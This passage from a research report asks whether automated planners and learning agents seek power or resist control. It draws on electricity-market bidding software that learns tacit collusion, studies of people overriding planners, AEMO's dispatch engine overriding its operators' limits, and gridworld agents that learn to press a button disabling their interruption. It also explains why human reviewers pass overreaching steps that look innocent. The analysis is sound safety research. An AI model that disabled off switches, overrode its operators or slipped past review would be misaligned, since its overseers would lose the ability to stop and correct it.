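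| | Offer 100 MW | Offer 69 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly profit calculated by a model that fixes the price at $30 | $1,000 | $690 |
| Hourly profit calculated by a model that includes the effect on the price | $1,000 | $2,760 |

Both models maximize profit by choosing how many megawatts to offer. The price-taking model sells all the available power. The price-making model holds back 31 MW, and the city pays $9,000 for the hour instead of $4,500, even though generating the power costs only $340 more. If rivals had nothing to offer at $60, the company could push the price up to the market's price cap.

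*Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders* (2024) distinguishes two ways of withholding capacity. Physical withholding means offering less power than the plant can produce, and economic withholding means asking for more than the power costs, so that the market buys less. Economic withholding is harder to spot in batteries, because an owner who refuses to sell at $50 may be inflating the price or may expect it to reach $80 in an hour.

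Amazon's learned ordering policy, which trained on a replay of past prices, was a price-taker in this sense. A program that learns from live results need not be a price-taker. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generators on a small grid with seven connection points and fixed demand. In each round, every generator's learning program set a price for each block of its output, and the market bought the cheapest combination that the lines could carry. Each program then received data on its own output and profit and the price at each point on the grid, but not its rivals' bids. It had no description of the grid or the market rules, and its only objective was total profit over time.

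High profits alone would not show that the programs had learned to cooperate against buyers, which economists call tacit collusion when there is no explicit agreement. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore looked for further signs:

- They forced one generator to chase immediate profit, to see whether the others would cut their prices for a while as a punishment and later raise them again.
- They retrained the programs with little memory and little weight on future profit, which should make collusion harder to learn.
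- They let each generator in turn take its most profitable immediate option. In a collusive arrangement, the first to do so gain briefly and then end up worse off as the others respond.

In some runs, the programs kept profits above the competitive level and showed signs of tacit collusion, although nobody had told them to collude. In other runs, profits were high without clear evidence of collusion. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that an earlier simulated electricity market by Abada and Lambin also produced collusion-like results.

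Planners that choose new transmission lines may soon account for strategic bidding by generating companies. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026) presents a planner that optimizes line capacity in a simulation where these companies learn to bid for profit. Such a planner's model includes how other parties would respond to what it builds, which AEMO's and GenX's descriptions of costs and capacity do not require.

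### Rival batteries with the same software

Collusion among simulated programs might not carry over to real markets, because simulated programs can practice for as long as researchers like against opponents that are learning in the same way. The best field evidence comes from Australia, where many battery owners set general goals, such as how much risk to accept, and leave the bidding to software. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) tested whether batteries that share a supplier compete properly with each other.

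Eschenbaum first estimated what stored energy was worth to each battery at each moment, since selling now means having less to sell later. He then took capacity that had gone unsold because the battery's bid was too high, lowered the bid, and recalculated the market outcome. If the battery would have earned more, its actual bid is hard to explain as an attempt to maximize its own owner's profit. He checked whether such bids made sense if the software also gave weight to the profits of other batteries with the same supplier but different owners. A weight of 0 means the software ignores those profits, and 1 means it counts them as fully as its own owner's.

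During the evening peak, the estimated weight was close to 1. Batteries did not make profitable sales that would have hurt rivals using the same software. The test found this effect only where one supplier ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national market but would grow with the number of batteries.

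Several checks supported the result. He repeated the analysis with 500 comparable groups of batteries from other suppliers in place of the batteries that shared a supplier, and none of those groups explained the bids as well. The pattern was also strongest in bids submitted within 15 minutes of delivery, when price forecasts are accurate, so it probably isn't a result of judging the bids with hindsight. However, the cost estimate assumes that all other bids would have stayed the same. And because the test infers the software's priorities from market data, it cannot show whether engineers wrote the other clients' profits into the objective, the software learned to favor those clients, or some other shared feature of the software had the same effect.

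### Whether market power counts as power-seeking

When a single company's planner withholds output to raise the price, it is usually not seeking power, because power-seeking has to go beyond what the designers intended. The company asked for profit and let the planner choose the bids, and the planner chose the most profitable ones. Acquiring resources this way harms other people, and customers and regulators may well object. But the company authorized it, so they have reason to object to the company as much as to its software.

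Learned collusion is harder to dismiss. A program that cuts its prices to punish a rival gives up profit now to keep an arrangement that earns more later. In effect, it gains influence over its competitors' behavior, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou warn that this could happen without the companies intending it or even noticing. In the Australian case, the owner of a battery that holds back loses a profitable sale. Other batteries on the same software benefit, but 83% of that benefit goes to different companies, which is presumably not what an owner who asked for profit wanted.

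However, these programs receive none of the money. They cannot spend the profit on servers or use it to make themselves harder to replace, and they have the same options the next day. Resources matter so much in arguments about instrumental convergence because an agent can use them to get more, which these programs cannot do. They also made no attempt to stay in operation.

On balance, collusion that no designer intended fits the wording of the definition, which includes influence. The simulations contain a mild form of it. Among planners in commercial use, the Australian batteries come closest to an exception, but whether they are one depends on how the suppliers built the software. If the suppliers deliberately programmed it to protect their other clients, the planner worked as intended and the companies have a competition problem. Either way, the behavior falls far short of accumulating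 power or resisting correction, so it weakens the claim that planners have never sought power but adds little support for the fear of a takeover.

### What the menu does and does not hold back

In these cases, planners acquired what their menus offered and their models or training rewarded. They stopped when more was no longer worth acquiring or when they reached a cap. When a way to acquire a resource was added to the menu, planners used it but did not search more widely for resources. This supports the action-menu explanation, although each menu was still a short list of specific decisions.

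Caps matter most when the rest of the design fails. Autopilot would usually stop well below its quota because its objective penalizes waste, whereas Slack's scaler was acting on a bad signal and had no such penalty to stop it. The cap contained the scaler but also delayed the recovery, so engineers will always be tempted to set caps high.

The bidding programs could use their bids to influence rivals once they could calculate, or learn from experience, how the market would respond. Yet their menus contained only prices and quantities, which look as harmless in advance as the output levels in a dispatch program. Checking the menu is therefore not enough, because an action's safety depends partly on how much the planner knows about its effects on other people.

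## Field studies of people who override planners

Bidding programs can push up electricity prices even when they can choose only prices and quantities, so checking a planner's allowed choices in advance may not catch every harmful plan. A person who reviews or carries out each plan might catch more. If these people are the reason planners have not sought power, they must notice when a plan would give the planner resources or influence, and stop it. Researchers have measured how people respond to planners' instructions, mostly in warehouses, shops and delivery vans, where companies want to know whether overriding the software costs them money.

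### How often people depart from the plan

Workers in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba receive instructions from a planner on which items to pack, in what order and in which box. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Typically they used a larger box than instructed, which takes longer to pack and uses more material.

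Sun and colleagues then built a planner that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and changes the instructions for those packages beforehand. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old planner or the new one. Among packages flagged as likely moves, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

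Delivery crews depart from their plans far more often. In a 2018 student project at MIT, *Learning from Route Plan Delivery for Last-Mile Delivery*, Li and Phillips compared a year of planned and actual routes at a large soft drink company, 55,525 in all. Crews changed the order of stops on 80% of routes in the United States and 46% in Mexico. Measured in straight lines between stops, the changed routes were 1.7% longer than planned in the United States and 12.1% longer in Mexico. Li and Phillips conclude that the changes added no economic value, but distance alone can't show that, because a crew may have been right to drive further to reach a shop before it closed.

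Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, computed the fastest order for each route in records of 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai. Couriers' next stops matched that order 47% of the time. The match rate fell from 65% with two packages left to below 30% with 14 or more. The researchers did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so the 47% measures how often couriers' choices matched a planner's, not how often they followed its advice.

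At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets discounts by default and managers can override it. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that managers overrode about 7% of daily prices, but those prices accounted for 15% of revenue.

### Why people override, and what it costs

Overrides help most when people know something the planner doesn't. A retailer of replacement car parts let its merchants override a stocking tool. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha found that these overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall, lowering it for mature and declining products but raising it for products whose sales were still growing. This is probably because new products have little sales history for software to learn from. *Introducing Human Discretion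 to Predictive Analytics* describes the same pattern in forecasts at another large retailer, where managers improved on the model when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain. They did worse than the model when colleagues pressured them or their incentives were misaligned.

Human judgment also did better in a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was five percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists than with the managers' lists.

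Many overrides have more to do with effort than with better information. Sun and colleagues distinguish workers who know something the planner doesn't from workers who are unwilling or unable to follow a complicated instruction exactly. Couriers in Shanghai preferred nearby stops, even when going further first would have shortened the whole route. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul estimate that a courier would pass over the best next stop if it was about 37% further away, in both distance and time, than an alternative. The couriers' routes had a median predicted travel time 54% longer than the computed best.

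People also override planners out of distrust and habit. Managers at Zalando told researchers that they sometimes distrusted the algorithm because they could not see how it chose a price. They also always set the same discount in every country because they had too many products and markets to price each country separately, as the algorithm did. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who repeatedly delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not.

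Zalando measured the effect of its managers' overrides by secretly blocking some of them. The first experiment, with about 33,000 products, covered only overrides that the company's forecasts ranked in the worse half. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The second experiment covered 650,000 products and blocked overrides regardless of how the forecasts ranked them. For the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change detectably. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, so the managers' good and bad decisions roughly cancelled out.

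*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a Chinese vending machine company. It randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules for changing the software's restocking decisions: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two reductions per machine. Compared with no overrides, unlimited overrides cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. The two-reduction limit cut stock by 1.28% with no loss of sales, because workers chose more carefully which products to cut.

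### Has anyone refused a plan that would gain power?

None of these studies records a person rejecting a plan because it would have given the planner more resources or influence than its designers intended. Such a case might exist in a company's files or in research on other software. But the planners in these studies chose boxes, stops, discounts and stock levels, so the workers had no such plan to reject. The high override rates therefore don't show that people have been holding back power-seeking planners, and neither do the many unapproved dispatch runs at PJM.

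The experiments at Zalando and the vending company also test what happens without overrides. Both companies randomly removed people's right to override and kept the same planner, whereas Google restricted its cooling software when it removed the approval step. Without overrides, some products had higher prices and vending machines were slightly fuller, and neither group of researchers reports anything resembling power-seeking. This supports the earlier comparison of grid operators, in which human approval of each plan seemed unnecessary as long as a planner's other limits held. However, Zalando's two experiments lasted only 15 and 13 days, and workers still filled the vending machines by hand.

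A better test of human review gives people plans that go beyond the task, as Yan (2026) did in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The study used a simulated AI assistant and 113 people who did not work in software. Over a scripted day, the assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people approved or denied each action individually. They let through 40% of the overreaching actions and spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

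Approval rates depended heavily on the action. About a third of people approved buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and about a third approved reading the user's private messages. But 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which looks helpful. If a scheme needed three approvals and people judged each step independently, three steps as innocent-looking as the call would all pass about 69% of the time, compared with about 3% for three steps like the lounge pass. Human review is therefore a real obstacle to a plan that looks suspicious, but much less of one when each step looks ordinary.

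Yan's participants had nothing of their own at stake, and people might be stricter with their own money and messages. None of the actions would have given the assistant lasting power. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that human reviewers reliably block actions that go beyond the task.

People can also weaken the limits on a planner. Zalando's engineers gave its pricing algorithm "safety guardrails", such as a maximum week-to-week price change. Huelden and colleagues point out that managers who override a price may break these limits. Other managers approve the overrides, but in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they check only whether the overall discount level suits the country.

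### People as a limit on what plans can do

In a better version of the human-loop explanation, people would limit a power-seeking planner just by doing their jobs, without having to refuse anything. A packing planner affects the world only through a worker who puts items into boxes, and ORION only through a driver who makes deliveries. Neither planner could rent a server, because its instructions cannot express the request and the person receiving them has no authority to carry it out.

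Workers also follow instructions imperfectly, which makes long schemes unreliable even when the workers don't know about them. If a scheme needed workers to follow 20 instructions exactly, and they departed from each one independently with the 5.8% chance measured at Alibaba, it would succeed only about 30% of the time.

But a planner can adapt to people who don't always follow it. Alibaba's new planner predicts where workers will depart from its packing instructions and changes the instructions so that fewer workers do. Most of the planners described so far don't model how people will respond to a plan, so this one has a wider model scope, which is an important difference. It is harmless because it can use the prediction only to adjust packing instructions, which here means accommodating the workers. If it could also choose how to word an instruction or whom to send it to, the same objective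 could reward persuasion.

The other limit, the worker's narrow job, comes mainly from the format of the instructions. People can sign contracts, phone suppliers and plug in machines, so a planner that could send any written request to an obedient person would have a very wide range of actions. Whether the person limits such a planner depends on how readily people defer to automated advice.

The evidence on deference to algorithms is mixed. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment in a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul review other experiments in which people relied on an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. These findings are compatible, but together they are not very reassuring, because people would see no mistake in a plan that gained power while doing its assigned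 job well.

Being able to override an algorithm can make people delegate more decisions to it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants in a laboratory market could use a pricing algorithm that had learned to collude. Between 45% and 86% delegated to it, and significantly more did so when they could override its decisions. Even so, prices ended up lower than when two people competed without the algorithm. Of all the studies, this one comes closest to showing people undoing a planner's market power. However, prices were also lower when participants could not override the algorithm after delegating, so overrides cannot fully explain the result.

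Drivers and packers depart from plans that are tiring, unfamiliar or based on bad information. Their reasons have little to do with whether a plan is dangerous, so they would readily follow one that gained power for the software and saved them a trip.

Companies also have good commercial reasons to reduce overrides, and Amazon did so by making its buyers justify theirs. Huelden and colleagues suggest using the predicted difference in profit margin to identify and block bad overrides. This could work well for discounts, but it would be a poor way to preserve human oversight in general. If a manager overrode a planner because it was gaining influence it should not have, the forecast would include only the lost profit, and the filter would block the override.

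## Failures, harms and shutdowns on record

Drivers and packers override planners one decision at a time, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. Larger breakdowns are a better place to look for resistance to shutdown, because managers must then decide whether to keep using the planner. Southwest Airlines, Australia's electricity market operator and Boston's public schools have each had to make that decision publicly.

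### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

After a storm, an airline has to rematch its aircraft, crews and passengers. Southwest used separate programs for this. One, which staff called the Baker, optimized changes to aircraft and passenger routes but contained very little about crews, according to the pilots' union's testimony to the US Senate, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Murray, 2023). Another, SkySolver, reassigned pilots and flight attendants, and its solutions could contradict the Baker's.

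Southwest's chief operating officer gave the airline's account at the same hearing, in testimony also titled *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023). According to the testimony, the storm reached Denver on December 21. Over the next two days, Southwest cancelled almost every flight there and at Chicago Midway, its two largest stations, where a quarter of its flight crews start work. Crews usually work a three-day sequence of flights, so when a crew was stuck in Denver, its later flights from other cities also had no crew.

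The crew software kept running throughout, but it could not reassign crews without up-to-date schedules, and staff could not record the changes fast enough. To illustrate with invented figures, if 300 changes come in every hour and staff can enter 200, then after ten hours 1,000 changes are waiting, which is five hours of work. The program is then planning with crew positions that are hours old, and its bad assignments cause more changes. Murray quotes Southwest's chief executive as saying the technology was having to "solve problems that were already in the past".

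Staff resorted to matching crews with aircraft using pencil and paper. On December 26 Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days, which gave it time to get crews and aircraft into position. It returned to a full schedule on December 30. Murray argues that the cancellations caused even more missed connections between crews and planes, because very few of the cancelled flights lacked a captain and first officer. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were traveling as passengers, and Southwest flew 517 planes empty in total during the breakdown.

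Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023). Transport Topics' *Southwest Reaches $140 Million Settlement for 2022 Meltdown* reports that the airline estimated the cost at more than $1.1 billion.

The $140 million penalty was for slow or improper refunds, late flight notifications and inadequate customer service. As part of the settlement, the department closed a separate investigation into whether Southwest had scheduled flights unrealistically, without a finding either way. The order therefore doesn't establish why the crew software failed, and the explanation comes from two parties with opposing interests. Both say the volume of late changes overwhelmed the software, but they disagree about who is to blame. Murray blames years of neglect. He notes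 that other airlines used SkySolver through the same storm without trouble, and that a similar breakdown at Southwest in October 2021 had led to over 2,200 cancellations.

### Australia's electricity market, June 2022

Australia's market rules limit how long very high electricity prices can last. When the total of a region's prices over seven days passes a threshold, a cap of 300 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour takes effect. AEMO's *NEM market suspension and operational challenges in June 2022* (2022) reports that fuel was expensive, many plants were out of service and winter demand was high when Queensland passed the threshold on June 12. New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia passed it the next day.

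With prices capped and costs high, many owners stopped offering power. AEMO's chief executive later said that owners had declared roughly a quarter of the mainland's generating fleet unavailable. AEMO can order plants to run, and by June 15 its orders covered almost 5,000 MW. Control-room staff worked out these orders largely by hand and entered them into the dispatch engine as extra constraints.

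The constraints began to contradict each other. For example, if a region needs 750 MW, the line into it carries at most 500 MW, and an order holds the region's only plant at 200 MW, no plan can satisfy all three. The engine then runs again with some constraints relaxed, and if that also fails, staff have to resolve the conflict. They normally do this for one or two five-minute intervals a year, but in the three days before the suspension they had to do it for about 200.

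Without a valid solution, AEMO could not calculate prices as the law required, so it suspended the market at 14:00 on June 15. The dispatch engine remained "fully operational" during the suspension, according to AEMO's *Market Suspension FAQs* (2022). Staff planned the output of many plants about a day ahead and used the engine to carry out their schedule, while prices came from a table based on earlier weeks. Normal pricing resumed on June 23, and the suspension ended the next day.

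AEMO concluded that the suspension was necessary. Nobody lost power involuntarily, although flow on the main link between New South Wales and Queensland exceeded its secure limit for about an hour on June 13.

During the suspension, AEMO's staff found that the engine "would override" the limits they had entered on individual plants and use the plants to relieve an overloaded line or a shortage of reserves. This appears to be an exception to the record of planners not resisting control.

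The likely cause is that the engine ranks constraints by the penalty for breaking them. Suppose staff hold a gas plant at 50 MW to save fuel. Each megawatt above that carries a penalty of $1 million, and each megawatt of overload on a nearby line carries a penalty of $5 million (both figures are invented). If each extra megawatt from the plant reduces the overload by a megawatt, breaking the hold lowers the total penalty by $4 million per megawatt.

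From around June 16, staff mostly used AEMO's standard constraint for non-conforming plants. The penalty for violating it was then about $17.5 million per megawatt. With that penalty, the engine in the example would leave the plant at 50 MW and allow the overload.

The override was not power-seeking, because people had chosen the penalties and the engine gained nothing it could use later. But it shows that a planner can overrule its operators without any information about them, if it treats their instruction as one penalty among others and obeying would incur a larger one. A planner could also ignore a stop command given in this form.

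### Boston's school start times, 2017 and 2018

About half of Boston's 55,000 public school students take a bus to one of 125 schools, according to INFORMS's *2019 Edelman Finalist Boston Public Schools*. One bus can serve several schools if their start times are far enough apart, so the timetable affects how many buses the district needs. A team from MIT won a competition to plan the routes, and its software also produced a new timetable for the fall of 2018.

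The timetable did well on the district's goals. High schools would start later so that teenagers could sleep, younger children would get home earlier, and good start times would be spread more evenly. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), by the law professor Ellen Goodman, reports that about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the old timetable, the highest share was only 39%, among white students.

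However, the plan moved 84% of the schools' start times, in some cases from 9:30 to 7:15. The School Committee adopted it unanimously on December 6, 2017, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won’t Change Start Times in 2018*. Parents then learned that earlier dismissals would leave them paying for more after-school care, as GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reports, and that some families with several children would have to follow three different bus schedules.

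More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. Most of the protesters the MIT team noticed came from wealthier areas, but civil rights groups also opposed it, because poorer families are less able to rearrange their days. The district had consulted about 10,000 people beforehand but had not shown them clearly how their own schedules might change.

On December 22 the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he accepted that the changes caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". He still thought the timetable would have met its academic goals. The district gave up as much as $15 million in savings but kept the program's bus routes, which saved $3 million to $5 million a year.

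### How the planners failed

| Type of failure | Planner | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Southwest's crew program | It lacked current crew assignments |
| Missing constraint | Southwest's aircraft program | Its plans did not match the crews available |
| Overload | Australia's dispatch engine | Manual orders conflicted faster than staff could resolve them |
| Costs to people whom the objective ignored | Boston's timetable program | It scored well by disrupting thousands of families |

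In both cases of overwhelming volume, staff time ran out before computing time did. Southwest's program relied on staff to enter crew changes, and Australia's relied on staff to sort out contradictions. Neither organization had enough people to do this work in a crisis, when it mattered most.

Boston's failure most closely resembles a standard worry about AI. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Russell (2014) pointed out that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often set the others "to extreme values". If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad for them.

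Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, such as an app's advertising revenue and its users' well-being. More of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot an objective that counts only some of the attributes. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. The proof is short:

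1. Suppose a missing attribute is still above its minimum.
2. Lowering it slightly frees some resources.
3. The robot can use those resources to raise an attribute that does count.
4. So the robot could still improve its score, and this was not the final state.

Keeping start times roughly the same mattered a lot to Boston's families, but the plan evidently gave it too little weight. Suppose one timetable saves $15 million and moves 84% of schools, while another, invented for this example, saves $14.9 million and moves 20%. A program that gives stability no weight picks the first because it saves $100,000 more. If the program counted each percentage point of schools moved as a $10,000 cost, it would pick the second, because the first moves 64 points more and would be charged an extra $640,000. Goodman suggests that running the program again with more weight on stability might have produced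 a plan that more families would accept.

The theorem applies only when giving up the missing attribute helps the objective. The Baker also left out something important, but making crews as unavailable as possible would not have helped its objective. It produced plans that didn't suit them. Even where the theorem applies, the harm can be mild if the missing attribute's minimum is tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the missing attribute can fall far enough and no gain in the other attributes can make up for it. In Boston, by contrast, no school would have started before 7:15. Limits on the actions available to a planner thus also limit the ordinary harm it can do.

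People's control over a planner could itself be an attribute missing from its objective. If human oversight used time or money that would otherwise improve the score, a planner able to reduce oversight would do so, even if it had no use for power. None of the programs at Southwest, AEMO or Boston's schools could make decisions that reduced oversight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a remedy in which people keep updating the objective as they see the results, which works only as long as the planner's actions don't prevent those updates. Boston's school district could still make them because the timetable would take effect only if the district went ahead with it.

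### Did any of them resist being stopped?

None of these planners showed any sign of acting to stay in use. But the three cases are limited evidence about shutdown, because nobody switched a planner off in any of them. Southwest's staff worked around a crew program that was still running, AEMO suspended a market while its engine kept sending out targets, and Boston rejected one plan but kept using the routing software. The halting of Remote Agent in 1999 is a clearer example of a shutdown, and it also met no resistance.

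The planners also had almost no means of resisting shutdown. They could choose aircraft routes, crew assignments, plant outputs, bus routes and start times. A dispatch engine could conceivably make itself hard to stop by leaving the grid in a state that people could not manage by hand. To do that on purpose, it would need a model of how it would be stopped and what the operators would do next. AEMO's engine received its operators' decisions as constraints on power plants, and nothing in that data indicated that people might stop using the engine.

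News-based AI incident databases are unlikely to add much. Reporters covered the stranded passengers and the angry parents, but the most relevant detail in any of the three cases, the engine overriding its operators, takes up one sentence in a long technical report. Official documents are also selective. The Department of Transportation was enforcing consumer law and AEMO was meeting its reporting duties under the electricity rules, and neither was asking whether software had resisted control.

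### Depending on a planner

All three organizations kept using optimization planners afterward. Planning Boston's bus routes by hand used to take ten people a total of more than 3,000 hours, compared with about 30 minutes for the program. The district used the program for at least two years and cut its bus fleet by 7% in the first, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. To return to manual planning, the district would have to find the staff and buses again.

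Southwest responded to its breakdown by buying more optimization software. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) reports that the airline spent $112.4 million on its operations control center, including programs to help aircraft and crews recover from disruption. In the first nine months of 2025, Southwest ranked third among the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department attributed the improvement to these investments and waived the last $11 million of the airline's penalty. The spending was reasonable, since a crew program that handles mass cancellations should strand fewer people. It also left the airline with more planning software that it would struggle to do without.

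In Australia, staff needed the dispatch engine even to carry out the schedule they had worked out themselves. They could overrule the engine plant by plant, but sending new targets to plants across several states every five minutes would have been much harder without it.

A planner that is expensive to switch off is partly protected from shutdown, as a power-seeking system would seek to be. These planners did nothing to gain that protection. Managers adopted them to save money, then reassigned the people who used to do the work and used the planners to build schedules that nobody could produce by hand. This can still weaken human control, because an operator who suspects a fault has to weigh that possibility against the certain cost of stopping the planner.

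Operators' dependence on a planner would also give it more reason to resist shutdown, if it could. In the earlier two-hour dispatch example, blocking a stop was worth up to $180 when the operators' fallback cost $5,000 an hour. If the operators lost their skill at running the grid and that cost rose to $10,000 an hour, blocking would be worth up to $680. Maintaining the manual fallback therefore makes a planner easier to stop and reduces what it could gain by resisting. Southwest did a little of this after 2022, when it set up extra staff who can step in at the first sign of a scheduling backlog.

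## Experiments that widen what an agent can model and do

Researchers have built agents with both a reason to avoid a shutdown and an action that could prevent one, a combination that none of the planners described so far had. The first such agents acted in small simulated worlds, and more recent ones are language models that write emails and run code. Resisting a shutdown makes sense only for an agent that can affect the shutdown, has some way of knowing about it, and still has something to gain by running longer. These experiments can supply all three conditions.

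### An off switch in a small grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of test worlds, each a small grid. An agent moves one cell at a time. It earns 50 points for reaching a goal cell, loses one point per step, and has at most 100 steps.

In one of these worlds, the path to the goal runs through a narrow corridor with an interruption tile in it. An agent that enters the tile has a 50% chance of getting stuck there until the episode ends, still losing a point per step. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a detour.

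*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same kind of world, with a direct route of 8 steps and a route past the button of 12. An agent that gets through therefore earns 42 points on the direct route and 38 on the longer one. An agent that gets stuck scores about −100, so the direct route averages 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29 points. The detour lowers the score of a successful run by four points but raises the average score by 67.

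Leike and colleagues trained two programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both use reinforcement learning, learning from rewards by trial and error. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow was indifferent to the interruptions and did not.

A2C learned from its scores alone to avoid being stopped. No engineer had modeled the stop or specified what the button was for. The click-maximizing recommender described earlier could learn to change users' opinions in a similar way.

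### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

Earlier theoretical work had predicted that the two programs would differ. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. These shutdowns lower the average reward for a trip outside to about 0.5, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes carried in.

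*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that installing a kill switch is easy, but training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it is difficult. Whether an agent learns to avoid the switch depends partly on its learning rule. Many agents estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state, and after every step they move that estimate toward a target.

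- In Q-learning, the target is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best action available next.
- In Sarsa, the target is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the action that the agent actually takes next.

Suppose the best next action is worth 10 points, standing still is worth 0, and an operator forces the agent to stand still half the time. Ignoring the slight discount that both rules usually apply to the value of the next action, the Q-learning target is always 10, whereas the Sarsa target averages 5. An agent using Sarsa will gradually learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, but an agent using Q-learning will not.

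Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible" in this sense. Sarsa is not, but a simple change fixes it. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, while A2C resembles Sarsa in learning from the actions it takes. Even so, Rainbow's indifference depended on the program recording the move that took place, instead of the one it had chosen, when the interruption overrode a move to the left. Otherwise the interruptions would have lowered its estimate of the value of moving left.

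The proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If stops always worked, the agent might never learn what happens when it isn't stopped, so the proof allows stops to fail early in training. Under one schedule that satisfies the conditions, a stop works 90% of the time on the agent's hundredth visit to a state and 99% on its ten-thousandth. Those failure rates might be acceptable if a failed stop means that a robot gets wet, but not if it means that the robot hits someone.

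An agent that correctly accounts for its own interruptions is less safe. In another of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can get a reward of 0.9 at every step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step by going through a state where people stop it at least half the time. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the first option is worth 1.8 and the second at most 1.75, so the agent chooses the smaller reward per step to avoid the interruptions.

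Q-learning avoids this problem by valuing actions as if nobody would ever interrupt the agent again. It ignores the off switch for much the same reason a dispatch program does, though here the designers left interruptions out on purpose. Limiting what an agent models can therefore be a deliberate safeguard, but an engineer who later included interruptions to make the agent's predictions more realistic would remove that safeguard.

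An agent may also accept being stopped because it doesn't recognize the interruption. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the same grid without explaining the symbols. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best score on the hidden safety measure because it walked straight into the interruption tile. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an item to collect, and after being stopped, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". This mistake could not be told apart from a willingness to be interrupted by the safety score alone. Similarly, when an ordinary planner is shut down without incident, the shutdown alone doesn't show whether the planner was willing to be stopped or didn't recognize what was happening.

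### Taking the ramps away

Simulated agents have also taken control of objects even though they got no direct reward for handling them. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of agents played hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

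For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move. After about 25 million games, the hiders used this time to build shelters out of boxes and lock the boxes in place. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. Within 10 million more games, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building the shelter.

Baker and colleagues had expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box they could.

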